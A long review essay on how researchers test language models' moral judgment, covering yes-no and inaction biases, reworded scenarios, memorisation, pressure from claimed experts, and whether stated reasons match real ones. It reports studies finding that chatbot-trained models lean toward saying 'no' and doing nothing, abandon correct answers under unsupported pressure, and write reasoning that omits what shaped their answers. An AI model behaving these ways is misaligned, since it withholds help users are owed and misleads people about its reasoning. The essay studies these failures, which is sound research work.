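Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave people and models the same questions. In one of their everyday scenarios, someone is in an important meeting when their roommate has a serious problem. The question is either whether they leave to help or whether they stay, depending on the version.

Suppose a model answers "no" to each version 60% of the time. It then favours helping in 40% of its answers to the first version, where "yes" means helping, and 60% to the second, where "no" means helping. The choice is the same in both versions, so this 20-point difference is a yes-no bias. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the average difference was 4.6 points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama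 3.1.

The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. When people had to choose between self-interest and helping others, they chose to help about half the time, whether or not helping required them to act. The models also chose to help about half the time when helping required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing. Part of the preference for inaction could reflect a moral view, since many philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it, but no moral view could justify a preference for the word "no".

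*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version Meta had trained as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without that training didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. Training a model to please the people who rate its answers may therefore have created the biases.

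### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

A model can favor "no" for several reasons. If the options always appear as "yes or no", a model that prefers the second option will look the same as one that prefers the word "no". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these preferences by varying the question and the order of the options independently. The table shows how three imaginary models would answer.

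| Question | Order of options | Model that approves of the act | Model that always says "no" | Model that always picks the second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | yes, no | yes | no | no |
| Do you approve? | no, yes | yes | no | yes |
| Do you oppose? | yes, no | no | no | no |
| Do you oppose? | no, yes | no | no | yes |

An ordinary reversed-question test includes only the first and third rows, where the last two models give the same answers. Across all four rows, each of the three models gives a different pattern of answers. Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. This shows whether a model favors an answer because it affirms or rejects what the question proposes, regardless of the answer's wording or position. Huang calls this tendency verdict attachment.

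Huang's study, first posted in July 2026 and revised in November, covers twenty moral dilemmas, ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 1.35 million answers. The largest apparent yes-no biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. The pull of the word reached −0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values mean a pull towards "no".

In some of the newest models, by contrast, reversing the question barely changed the answers, but only because opposing biases cancelled out. GPT-5.6 Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as it reasoned more, while its apparent yes-no bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. A researcher who used only the reversed question would have missed both the verdict attachment and its decline.

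Huang also explains why the same model can look biased on one test and unbiased on another. Let v be the model's stance on a dilemma, which Huang measured with graded ratings instead of a yes-or-no question. Let m be the strength of the irrelevant pull, and let s be smaller the more decisively the model turns its stance into a verdict. The probability that it approves of the act is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v ± m) / s))

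The sign depends on which form of the question the model is given. Suppose m and s are both 0.3. If the model favors neither answer (v = 0), it approves 73% of the time with one form and 27% with the other. If it strongly favors approval (v = 1.5), the figures are 99.8% and 98.2%. The pull is equally strong in both cases, but it only changes the verdict when v is close to 0.

A high score on clear-cut scenarios is therefore poor evidence that a model is free of these pulls. Gemini 3 Flash showed almost no overall bias on Huang's dilemmas, but it was close to undecided on only three of them, and according to the formula, a pull towards the first option was partly offsetting a stronger pull towards "no". GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, also showed almost no bias, but it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so its result is much better evidence of robustness.

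Huang's results refine those of Cheung and colleagues more than they contradict them. Models do change their verdicts when an equivalent question takes a different form, but this is not a single tendency to say no. Both explanations undermine the validity of a moral test equally, since neither word order nor word choice is morally relevant. Huang's study included no people, so it can't show whether they have the same hidden biases, though survey researchers have long known that the order of answers affects people too.

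Letting the models answer in their own words seems to remove much of the problem. Huang asked them what they would do, then used other models to classify the answers. About 97.5% of the answers committed to one course of action. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and never gave the same answer opposite verdicts. The verdicts also correlated well with the graded ratings (median 0.87).

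### One letter changes the act

Schröder and colleagues looked for the opposite failure, in which the facts change but the answer doesn't. In one of their 30 pairs of scenarios, someone cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him. They then changed one letter, turning "shame" into "shave". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48 on a scale from −4 to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82.

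Across all the pairs, the average change was 2.20 points for people, 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, and 1.25 for Centaur, the largest of any model. People and models received the same instructions, including a warning that strange wording wasn't a mistake, but the models also saw some scenarios with ratings beforehand. Schröder and colleagues think the original scenarios, or text much like them, were in the models' training data, and that the models responded to the similar wording instead of the new meaning.

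The original scenarios came from a 2023 study led by Danica Dillion, in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. In a 2026 reply, *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues object that many of the reworded scenarios hardly make sense. In one, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. In another, someone closes a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in. If people have no settled view of such acts, a model's failure to match their average rating is hard to interpret.

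Dillion and colleagues wrote 72 new scenarios by changing the harm, the help, the victim's vulnerability or the person's intentions in 72 old ones. They had 727 Americans rate the scenarios. Ratings from four models, including GPT-5, correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97 to 0.98 for the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 for the new ones. The researchers also report that models matched people better on scenarios that people found clear.

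Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. Its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.53 on Schröder's reworded scenarios but at least 0.89 on Dillion's new ones, so the choice of scenarios made a large difference. Confusing wording can't fully explain the lower correlation, because some of Schröder's rewordings are clear. In one pair of scenarios, someone finds an expensive briefcase and tries to locate either its owner or its key. People's average rating fell from 3.36 for the owner to −0.47 for the key, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.64 to 3.74.

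Dillion's new scenarios also changed more of the wording. A model that relied on wording could respond to the difference between a sentence about a serious injury and one about a minor insult, but not to a single changed letter, so the two results are compatible. A better test of today's strongest models would use small edits that people find clear and that reverse the moral verdict.

The reply also recommends asking models directly how much people's ratings would vary, or what share of people would choose each rating. Researchers often estimate disagreement by putting the same question to a model hundreds of times and treating the answers as if they came from different people. Dillion and colleagues mostly got closer to the real spread by asking directly. Asking directly is useful for predicting survey results, but on a test of moral judgment it would change what the score measures, because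 the model would be reporting other people's opinions instead of judging the case.

### Giving way to pressure

Changing an answer under pressure can be reasonable, since an expert's disagreement may be a good reason to think again. But a sensible respondent should change wrong answers more readily than right ones. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether models do this. They told the models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving any reasons.

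Kim and Flanigan tested nine models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen. The factual questions came from MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the moral questions came from ETHICS. Every question had two options. They compared how often models corrected a wrong answer under helpful pressure with how often they abandoned a right one under misleading pressure.

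| Questions | Correct before any pressure | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 50.3% | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

The ratio is the share of wrong answers corrected divided by the share of right answers abandoned, calculated for each model and then averaged. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can tell helpful from misleading pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones. Asking the models to reason first made them change their answers more often under both kinds of pressure, and telling them to judge independently made them do so less often under both.

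The first column of the table suggests another explanation. The models' first answers to the moral questions were only about as accurate as guessing, which would give 50%, so there is little reason to expect their second answers to be more accurate. Factual questions show the same pattern when accuracy is low. The two models with the lowest factual accuracy, 53% and 58%, had factual ratios of 1.05 and 0.97, similar to the moral ratios.

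Chance accuracy is also surprising because nearly everyone agrees on the test's clear-cut cases. The way the researchers turned ETHICS into two-option questions may have lowered accuracy, or they may have used many ambiguous cases. Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer, and the models still abandoned right answers more often on moral questions. But they didn't require the shared answer to match the key, so this doesn't remove the problem.

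The study shows that unsupported claims about what experts think can change many of these models' moral answers. GPT-4o abandoned 13% of its right answers, and GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68%. But the study doesn't establish that the moral content of the questions makes models worse at resisting bad pressure. A repeat would need questions that the models usually get right, newer models, and a group of people under the same pressure, since people often give way to experts and majorities too.

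### Items that models have already seen

Philosophers and psychologists have discussed the Heinz dilemma and the trolley problem for decades, and much of that discussion is in the text used to train language models. The training text may contain a test's exact questions and answers. More often, it will contain the standard arguments about a famous case and the considerations experts think matter. A model can then give a good answer by repeating those arguments, even if it couldn't have worked them out itself. Students who have taken an ethics course have a similar advantage, but few have read as many discussions of the same case as the training text contains.

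Researchers can check for memorisation by testing the model on new items. A lower score isn't enough to show memorisation, because the new items may be harder, so researchers also need to test people on both sets. Suppose a model scores 95% on old items and 85% on new ones, while people score 90% and 88%. The new items seem to be about two points harder, so memorisation or some other difference must explain the other eight points of the model's drop.

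Dillion and colleagues' study has this design, although it measures distance from people's average ratings instead of correct answers. The models' average error was 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios (95% interval −0.04 to 0.20). For comparison, when the researchers randomly split their human sample in half, the two halves' averages differed by 0.23 points. Memory of particular scenarios therefore explains little of how well these models matched people.

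Using new items doesn't rule out every kind of memory, because a model that has learned what people generally think about theft can apply it to a theft it has never read about. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts from early 2025 to reduce overlap with their models' training data, but they had no matching set of older posts, so they couldn't measure how much memory would have helped.

Altering a famous item is a tougher check because the remembered answer is now wrong. Schröder and colleagues cite an example from tests of whether models can infer what people believe. In the standard version, someone can't see what is inside a container. When Hu and others made the container transparent, the models often answered as if it were still opaque. The reworded moral scenarios work the same way. GPT-4o-mini's nearly unchanged ratings are what we would expect from a model that recognised the old sentence,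 but also from one that had never seen it and gave too little weight to a single word.

Some comparisons avoid the problem. Huang used twenty familiar dilemmas that the models may well have seen, but compared each model's answers to different forms of the same question about the same dilemma. Remembering the dilemma would affect every form, so it can't easily explain why the answers changed.

Schröder and colleagues published all their scenarios, including the altered ones, with people's average ratings, so developers may since have trained models on them. If a later model rates the beard and the briefcase as people do, researchers will need new pairs to find out whether it is responding to the change in meaning or reproducing ratings from its training data.

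## Do correct verdicts rest on moral reasons?

Altering a scenario can show which facts a verdict depends on, but a verdict can depend on the right facts for the wrong reason. In the airport example, someone cancels a lift she promised a friend because her father has had a stroke. A person judging the case may find this acceptable because the father's need is more urgent than the friend's. A model may give the same verdict only because people in its training text nearly always forgive someone who mentions a stroke in the family. Both verdicts would change if the father had only a mild cold. But if the stroke had happened ten years ago and the father was now well, the person would stop excusing the cancellation, while the model's verdict might stay the same.

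### Performance and competence

Julia Haas, Joshua May and others, several of them at Google DeepMind, discussed this problem in *Nature* in February 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of May's university, their paper centres on the distinction between moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Some researchers credit models with moral expertise, partly because many people prefer a model's ethical reasoning to another person's, or even to the *New York Times*'s Ethicist column. May objects that this shows only performance.

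The paper describes three obstacles to testing for competence. One is imitation, because models can repeat what they have read about the standard tests. Haas and her coauthors therefore want new cases in which the obvious answer is wrong. In one of their examples, artificial insemination creates a very unusual family relationship. A model might condemn the arrangement because it resembles incest, even though that objection doesn't apply.

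Another obstacle is that many considerations can matter. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The paper proposes changing many details of a scenario, some morally relevant and some not, to see which ones affect a model's answer. It also recommends varying the format, because in one case models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they chose from a list or wrote a short answer.

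The last obstacle is moral pluralism, which means that moral standards differ between cultures and areas of life. The paper suggests an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Pluralism also complicates the tests with replaceable details, because people disagree about which details are relevant. For example, the day of the week doesn't affect whether a lie is wrong, but it matters when someone asks an observant Jewish colleague to work on a Saturday.

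All these tests still examine only a model's answers. If a model passed them, its verdicts would follow the relevant considerations even in cases it couldn't have memorised. That seems to be most of what the definition of competence requires, and it is the main evidence we have about other people. Someone who thinks competence requires caring about the people involved would want more evidence than this. May doubts that current models are morally competent, but he also argues that nobody has adequate tests yet. If he is right about the tests, that supports suspending judgment more than concluding that the models lack competence.

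### The same verdict for different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons people and models give for their verdicts. They chose 500 items from ETHICS, leaving out many that a respondent could answer from factual common sense or by noticing a loaded word. Three people from a pool of five judged each item and, for most kinds of item, chose their reasons from a fixed list. Seven models did the same.

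The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of items. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.1% of items on average. With three annotators and two possible verdicts, this means all three agreed on about 82% of items, and the average annotator was in the majority about 94% of the time. The models therefore did slightly worse than the average annotator, although each annotator had an advantage because their own verdict counted toward the majority.

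The paper also reports chance-corrected agreement of about 0.85 for these models and 0.755 for people. Those figures aren't comparable, because a corrected value of 0.85 would mean that chance produces only about 22% agreement, which is far too low for items with two options.

When annotators judged an everyday act wrong, they could choose one or more of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. Machidon and colleagues measured how far two respondents' choices overlapped:

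overlap = principles both chose / principles at least one chose

If a person chooses harm and promise-keeping and a model chooses harm and respect, they share one of the three principles chosen between them, so the overlap is 0.33. The first two rows of the table show this overlap, and the other two show how often respondents chose the same single reason.

| Reasons compared | Two people | Person and model | Two frontier models |
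|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles that bear on an excuse | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Why an excuse works or fails | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Why someone does or doesn't deserve something | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The overlap in reasons is 0.35 between a person and a model, and only 0.42 between two people. Across the four rows, the figure for a person and a model is 83% to 89% of the figure for two people. We would therefore find most of this disagreement between any two annotators. The human figures may be higher than usual because all five annotators came from a similar Central European background. The person-and-model figures include four weaker open models, so we can't tell from them how the strongest models compare.

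The models' reasons do seem to differ somewhat from people's. If a model had learned which reasons people typically give, its reasons should overlap with an individual's more than two people's reasons overlap with each other, because it would lack personal quirks. These models overlapped with people less than people did with each other. Their reasons were also much more alike than people's were, and so were their errors about everyday norms.

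For everyday wrongs, people and the frontier models both chose harm most often as the principle, but the models chose respect more often than people did (25.7% of choices against 18.4%) and chose promise-keeping and truthfulness less often. People most often answered that a bad excuse was irrelevant, while the models most often called it morally wrong.

In one item, a person who is supposed to walk the dog soon says that he walked it yesterday. All three annotators marked this excuse as irrelevant, but several models marked it as morally wrong, which is an odd description of a weak excuse. A second item is less informative. Someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. Both descriptions are accurate, so this difference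 shows little.

### Do models only talk like principled people?

Kasat and colleagues accused models of moral ventriloquism mainly because 86% of the models' answers were at Kohlberg's two highest stages. Their comparison with people is weaker than it looks.

The three language models that assigned the stages gave similar average ratings, from 5.35 to 5.47, but all three may overrate answers that mention rights and dignity. The researchers could have checked this by having the same models rate people's answers to the same dilemmas. Without that comparison, we don't know how many people would have reached stage 5 under this scoring.

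The human figures are round numbers, with about half of people at stage 4. The paper cites the Moral Machine experiment as the source of its human baseline, but choices about whom a self-driving car should spare don't reveal a person's Kohlberg stage.

The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how far the models are from people. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The range across models is 0.20 to 0.76 in one caption, but every model is above 0.60 in another. The reported average is 0.71.

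The paper's percentages give a divergence of only 0.36 for all the answers combined. Single models can differ more from people than the combined answers do, but the average divergence across models could reach only about 0.70, even if each model had given all its answers at a single stage. The reported figures may be square roots of the divergence, which some software returns instead. Whichever figure is right, the models' answers are rated higher than the human reference, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

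Kasat and colleagues also call the models' consistency across dilemmas "near-robotic", because a measure of consistency was above 0.90. The version they describe compares models with one another, so it would stay the same if every model dropped a full stage on the dilemma about stolen food. The average stage did vary little between dilemmas, but a stage is a broad category. An answer about the right to life and one about a patient's right to know the truth can both be at stage 5 and still depend on different facts.

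Their most direct evidence is that some models gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices more typical of stage 3 or 4, which they call moral decoupling. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. One person may refuse to steal the drug for fear of prison, and another out of respect for the inventor's rights. Calling a choice "stage 3" therefore requires an assumption that the theory doesn't supply.

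A comparison between models also fails to show that training on human preferences produces the moral language. The paper says that Qwen3-30B Coder, a model specialised for programming, had a lower average stage because it had received less of that training. But its average in the paper's table is 5.33, higher than those of GPT-4o (5.22) and Qwen3-32B (5.00), a general model of about the same size.

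None of this proves that the models reason well. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that a model would get a high stage score whether it used moral principles or only the vocabulary of principled reasoning. As a better test, they suggest dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer supports the wrong action.

### Noticing what matters

Most test scenarios leave out nearly all irrelevant details, but in life people first have to notice which facts are morally important. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill by asking people and six models to list the relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 members of the public then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them.

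The researchers ran this once with 12 published cases and once with 12 new ones. For the new cases, they removed morally loaded words and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details. They analysed the comparisons with a model that gives each system a score β, with people's answers at 0. The chance that an assessor prefers a system's answer to a person's is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β))

The table converts the scores for identifying relevant features into these chances. A dash means that the difference from people was not statistically significant.

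| Model | Preferred to people on published cases | Preferred to people on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than people at any of the five tasks. On the new cases, three models did worse at identifying relevant features, and two of them, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighing those features. No model differed significantly from people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion.

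The researchers had picked the best of several human answers for each case, so a model that did worse than these might still have done better than the average person. The new cases also differed from the old ones in several ways, so the study can't show whether the irrelevant details, the missing moral vocabulary or the unfamiliar stories made them harder for the models. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because it had rewritten the new cases.

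Professional philosophers did no better than other people on the new cases. This may be because training in philosophy doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or because the assessors, who were members of the public, didn't give credit for considerations they hadn't noticed themselves.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers was more favourable to models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 1,000 cases, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details, an emotional story or an unrelated chat. They used software that compares the meanings of texts to check whether each model listed the same moral features both times. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed similar.

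This design isolates the effect of distraction, because it compares each case with and without the distraction. It doesn't check whether the features were the right ones, so a model that made the same mistake both times would pass. The researchers rely on earlier studies to argue that models do well on cases without distractions.

The two studies also tested different skills. In the first, the researchers removed morally loaded words, while in the second they selected the cases that scored highest on a dictionary of moral vocabulary, so that each would be a clear example. The newer models may be very good at ignoring noise around an obvious moral issue and still miss an issue that the wording doesn't signal.

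### Marking the reasoning itself

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts in moral philosophy write lists of criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Each list has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 for something very harmful to +3 for something essential. A model's score depends on the weighted criteria it satisfies, as judged by another language model.

The researchers mainly marked the reasoning that models write before their final answers. On average, the 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, 53% of those on identifying relevant considerations, and only 48% of those on integrating different considerations logically. The 81% is less impressive than it seems, because a model can satisfy a criterion about avoiding bad advice by giving no advice.

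Length also affects the scores, since a longer text has more chances to satisfy a criterion. The smallest model did best in three of the five model families. Chiu and colleagues suggest this is because small models write out more of their reasoning.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) replied in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the experts and the models had done different tasks. The experts had listed everything a good analysis might include, while the models had written one analysis each. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists of criteria too, then checked how much of the experts' lists these covered.

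| Model | Coverage by the model's own list | Score for its ordinary analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The first column shows that models can name most of the considerations that philosophers think of, so a low score for an analysis doesn't mean the model was unable to name what it left out. But the column hardly separates the best models from very small ones. Llama 3.1 8B covered more of the experts' lists than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary analyses were much worse.

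One explanation is that small models know a lot about morality but have trouble applying it. Another is that a long list of general points, such as considering everyone affected, will cover much of any expert's list. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by checking how well a list written for one dilemma covers the experts' criteria for another. If it covered 70%, most of the coverage in the table would come from points that aren't specific to the dilemma.

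Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' lists contained 2.26 times as many unique criteria as the experts'. Most of the extra criteria concern how to present an analysis, such as framing the dilemma in a balanced way, or how to acknowledge uncertainty. The lists had nearly equal numbers of unique criteria about consequences, duties and the obligations of particular roles, with 1,448 from the models and 1,330 from the experts.

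The reply's other main argument is that many of the experts' criteria were too specific. Under *MoReBench*'s own instructions, the criteria should be points that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the criteria broke this rule and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, since an answer can be good without following one philosopher's line of argument. But others were harder because they required a model both to name a consideration and to explain how it affected the conclusion. Giving that explanation is close to what competence means, and a more general criterion may no longer require it. Under the rewritten criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4 at 89.9.

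Zhu and Lazar note that a score of 60% or 70% means little without human scores on the same task. Chiu and colleagues provide a rough human comparison. They asked experts to write high-quality analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas, and two sets of these averaged 0.53 and 0.55. If that means 53 and 55 out of 100, most models in the reply did better than the experts. But the paper describes a scale from 0 to 100 and prints a formula that runs from −1 to 1. If the experts' scores are on the second scale, they are equivalent to about 77 out of 100, higher than any model's original score. Until someone clarifies which scale was used, the comparison can't show whether the models or the experts did better.

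In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar, who worked on several of these studies, argues that competence at judging single written cases is "either solved or solvable". The results support part of this claim, since current models, when asked, can list most of the considerations that experts list. But Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether those considerations produce the models' verdicts.

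### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A model may give a good reason that had nothing to do with its answer. Kasat and colleagues cite Turpin and others, who found that models' written reasoning left out what had influenced their answers. They also cite Chen and others, who later found similar failures in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. This problem affects every study that compares stated reasons. Machidon and colleagues say that their results concern the reasons models express, not the causes of the models' verdicts.

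*MoReBench* offers a little evidence on this point. Across 14 models, scores for the reasoning and the final answer correlated at only 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length, and neither correlation was statistically significant. But a model could reason well and then write a short answer that omits most of that reasoning. And for some commercial models, the researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning.

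Many psychologists think people often reach moral verdicts by intuition and find reasons afterwards. If so, the overlap of 0.42 between two people in Machidon's study also measures the reasons they gave, not what led them to their verdicts. It would be unfair to dismiss a model's reasons while taking a person's at face value, but the human tendency to rationalise doesn't make either group's explanations more reliable.

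A researcher could test whether a stated reason affected a judgment by removing it from the case. Respondents would first rate how acceptable it is to cancel a lift to the airport and name the fact that mattered most. New respondents, or fresh runs of the model, would then rate one version without that fact and another without a fact that nobody mentioned. If the stated reason was the real one, removing it should change the ratings more than removing the other fact. Ratings are better than yes-or-no verdicts because, if two facts are each enough to excuse the cancellation, removing one would leave the verdict unchanged but might still shift the rating.

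Lazar proposes looking at coherence across many cases. A model can easily invent a justification for either side of one dilemma, but inventing justifications that fit together across hundreds is harder. *Incoherent Values?*, a study he describes, used 100 sets of seven statements, each ordered from less to more desirable. Models compared every statement with 30 others. A model with coherent preferences should choose a statement over the same alternative more often the more desirable the statement is. The best models followed this pattern 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% for a model that hadn't been further trained to be an assistant.

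Some of the failures may be due to chance. Each comparison was repeated only 20 times, so a statement's share of wins could have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, enough to reverse the order of two statements with similar shares. The statements also covered many subjects besides morality. Coherence alone isn't enough to show that verdicts rest on moral reasons, since a consistently selfish person is coherent too.

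### When is performance enough?

For some purposes, it may not matter why a model gives the right answers. Suppose a company uses a model to sort bullying complaints into urgent and less urgent. If people checked 1,000 randomly chosen complaints and found no serious mistakes, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistakes was below 0.3%, even without knowing why the model sorted the complaints as it did.

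Even with that guarantee, a rate just under 0.3% would allow almost 3,000 serious mistakes among a million complaints. The guarantee also covers only the model tested and complaints like those in the sample, so the company would have to check again if either changed.

Haas and her coauthors argue that competence is probably the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. UAB Reporter gives organ transplant allocation as an example of where this matters. A model that prioritizes a patient because of medical need should handle an unusual patient better than one that has learned which descriptions usually receive priority. Competent people also make mistakes, but competence is a reason to expect good answers in untested cases.

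A user therefore needs less evidence of competence if they can sample the cases well in advance. The company can sample last month's complaints, but the developer of a general assistant can't sample every dilemma that people will bring to it next year, so the developer has more need to know what the assistant's verdicts depend on.

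## Do the scores predict conduct, and are they distinct from general ability?

Developers can't test an assistant on every dilemma users will bring to it, so they might hope to predict its behavior from a moral test score. They can do this only if models with higher scores also behave better outside the test. They also need to know whether the score adds any information to a general reasoning score, since a model that is better at everything will probably do better on moral tests too.

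Psychologists answer these questions with correlations. Convergent evidence is a strong correlation between a test and other tests of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a weaker correlation with tests of different constructs. Predictive evidence is a correlation with something outside the test, such as whether people return money they find. The table gives invented correlations among two moral tests, a general reasoning test and a measure of conduct.

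| Scores compared | Across people | Across language models |
|---|---|---|
| Two moral tests | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| First moral test and reasoning test | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Second moral test and reasoning test | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| First moral test and conduct | 0.30 | 0.10 |

In people, the moral tests agree with each other much more than with the reasoning test, which suggests that they share something besides reasoning. The language models' moral tests agree with each other even better, but each agrees still more with the reasoning test. A partial correlation shows how much of the agreement remains among respondents with the same reasoning score:

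r₁₂.₃ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

Here 1 and 2 are the moral tests and 3 is the reasoning test. The result is 0.56 for people and 0.15 for language models. The moral tests would seem to work better for language models than for people if we looked only at the 0.80.

### How well do moral tests predict what people do?

Moral tests don't predict people's conduct very well either. Blasi (1980) reviewed 75 studies in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action*, and 57 of them reported the expected link between moral reasoning and behaviour. But the correlations are typically about 0.3, so moral reasoning accounts for about 9% of the variance in conduct.

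In *The Moral Judgment of Juvenile Delinquents* (2006), Stams and colleagues combined 50 studies and found that young offenders scored, on average, 0.76 standard deviations below other young people. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, about 22% of the offenders would outscore the average non-offender.

Part of the reason is that a single act is a poor measure of how someone generally behaves. Hartshorne and May, in *Studies in Deceit* (1928), gave thousands of children chances to cheat, lie or steal. On average, honesty in one situation correlated with honesty in another at only about 0.23. If we treat 0.23 as the reliability of one act, even a perfect measure of general honesty could correlate with one act at no more than √0.23, or 0.48. For a record of ten acts, the reliability rises to 0.75 and the limit to 0.87. A correlation of 0.3 with one act is therefore stronger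 than it looks, and it is a fairer standard for language models than perfect prediction.

### Questionnaire answers and advice

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' answers on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with the advice the models gave. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The researchers also used questionnaires on sexism and racism, and ran each model five times.

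They first tested reliability by changing the questionnaire and checking how many answers stayed exactly the same. On average across the 17 models, 63% of answers to the moral questionnaire stayed the same when they reworded the items, and 58% did when they reversed the answer scale. Random choices among the six options would match 17% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 40% of its answers with the scale reversed.

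Some of these changes are variation between runs. When the researchers changed only the colon in "Your answer:" to a question mark, 88% of answers stayed the same on average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only 67%. It kept 62% after the rewording, so the new words probably changed few of its answers. The measure is also strict, counting a move from "slightly agree" to "moderately agree" as a change. Jung and colleagues judged the reliability moderate overall.

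The questionnaires did provide convergent evidence. As in people, models that gave more sexist answers also tended to give more racist ones, and models that valued authority more agreed more with patronising statements about women. Models that valued fairness more were slightly less hostile to women. But a general tendency to give respectable answers could explain the links between sexism, racism and fairness.

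To measure conduct, the researchers asked the models for advice on 227 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to tell colleagues about an event when the boss had deliberately excluded them. Each dilemma belonged to one of the five moral foundations. A model's conduct score was the share of dilemmas in which GPT-4o judged the model's advice to favour that foundation. On 100 answers that two of the researchers also labelled, GPT-4o agreed with them 88% of the time.

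The questionnaire scores did not predict the advice. Across 16 models, the correlation for every foundation was either negative or weakly positive. For example, a model that scored high on authority was not clearly more likely to advise people to respect authority. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, was excluded because it didn't follow the instructions well enough.

However, sixteen models are too few to rule out a link as strong as the one in people. If the true correlation were 0.3, a sample of this size would give a correlation of zero or less about 13% of the time. An observed correlation of zero has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.5. The five foundations aren't five independent tests, because the results all come from the same models.

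The models' advice also differed little. The highest and lowest fairness scores were 0.71 and 0.59, a gap of about five dilemmas out of 43. When respondents behave so similarly, a questionnaire has little variation to predict, and a different choice of dilemmas could easily change their ranking.

The scoring of some dilemmas is also debatable. In one, a much-loved dog has seriously injured a child, and advising the owner to put the dog down counts in favour of care. But one of the questionnaire's care items is that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. A model that agreed with that item and advised sparing the dog would be consistent, but the scoring would count its advice against it. In another, reporting a colleague's poor work to a manager counts as loyalty to the group, although many people would call it disloyal.

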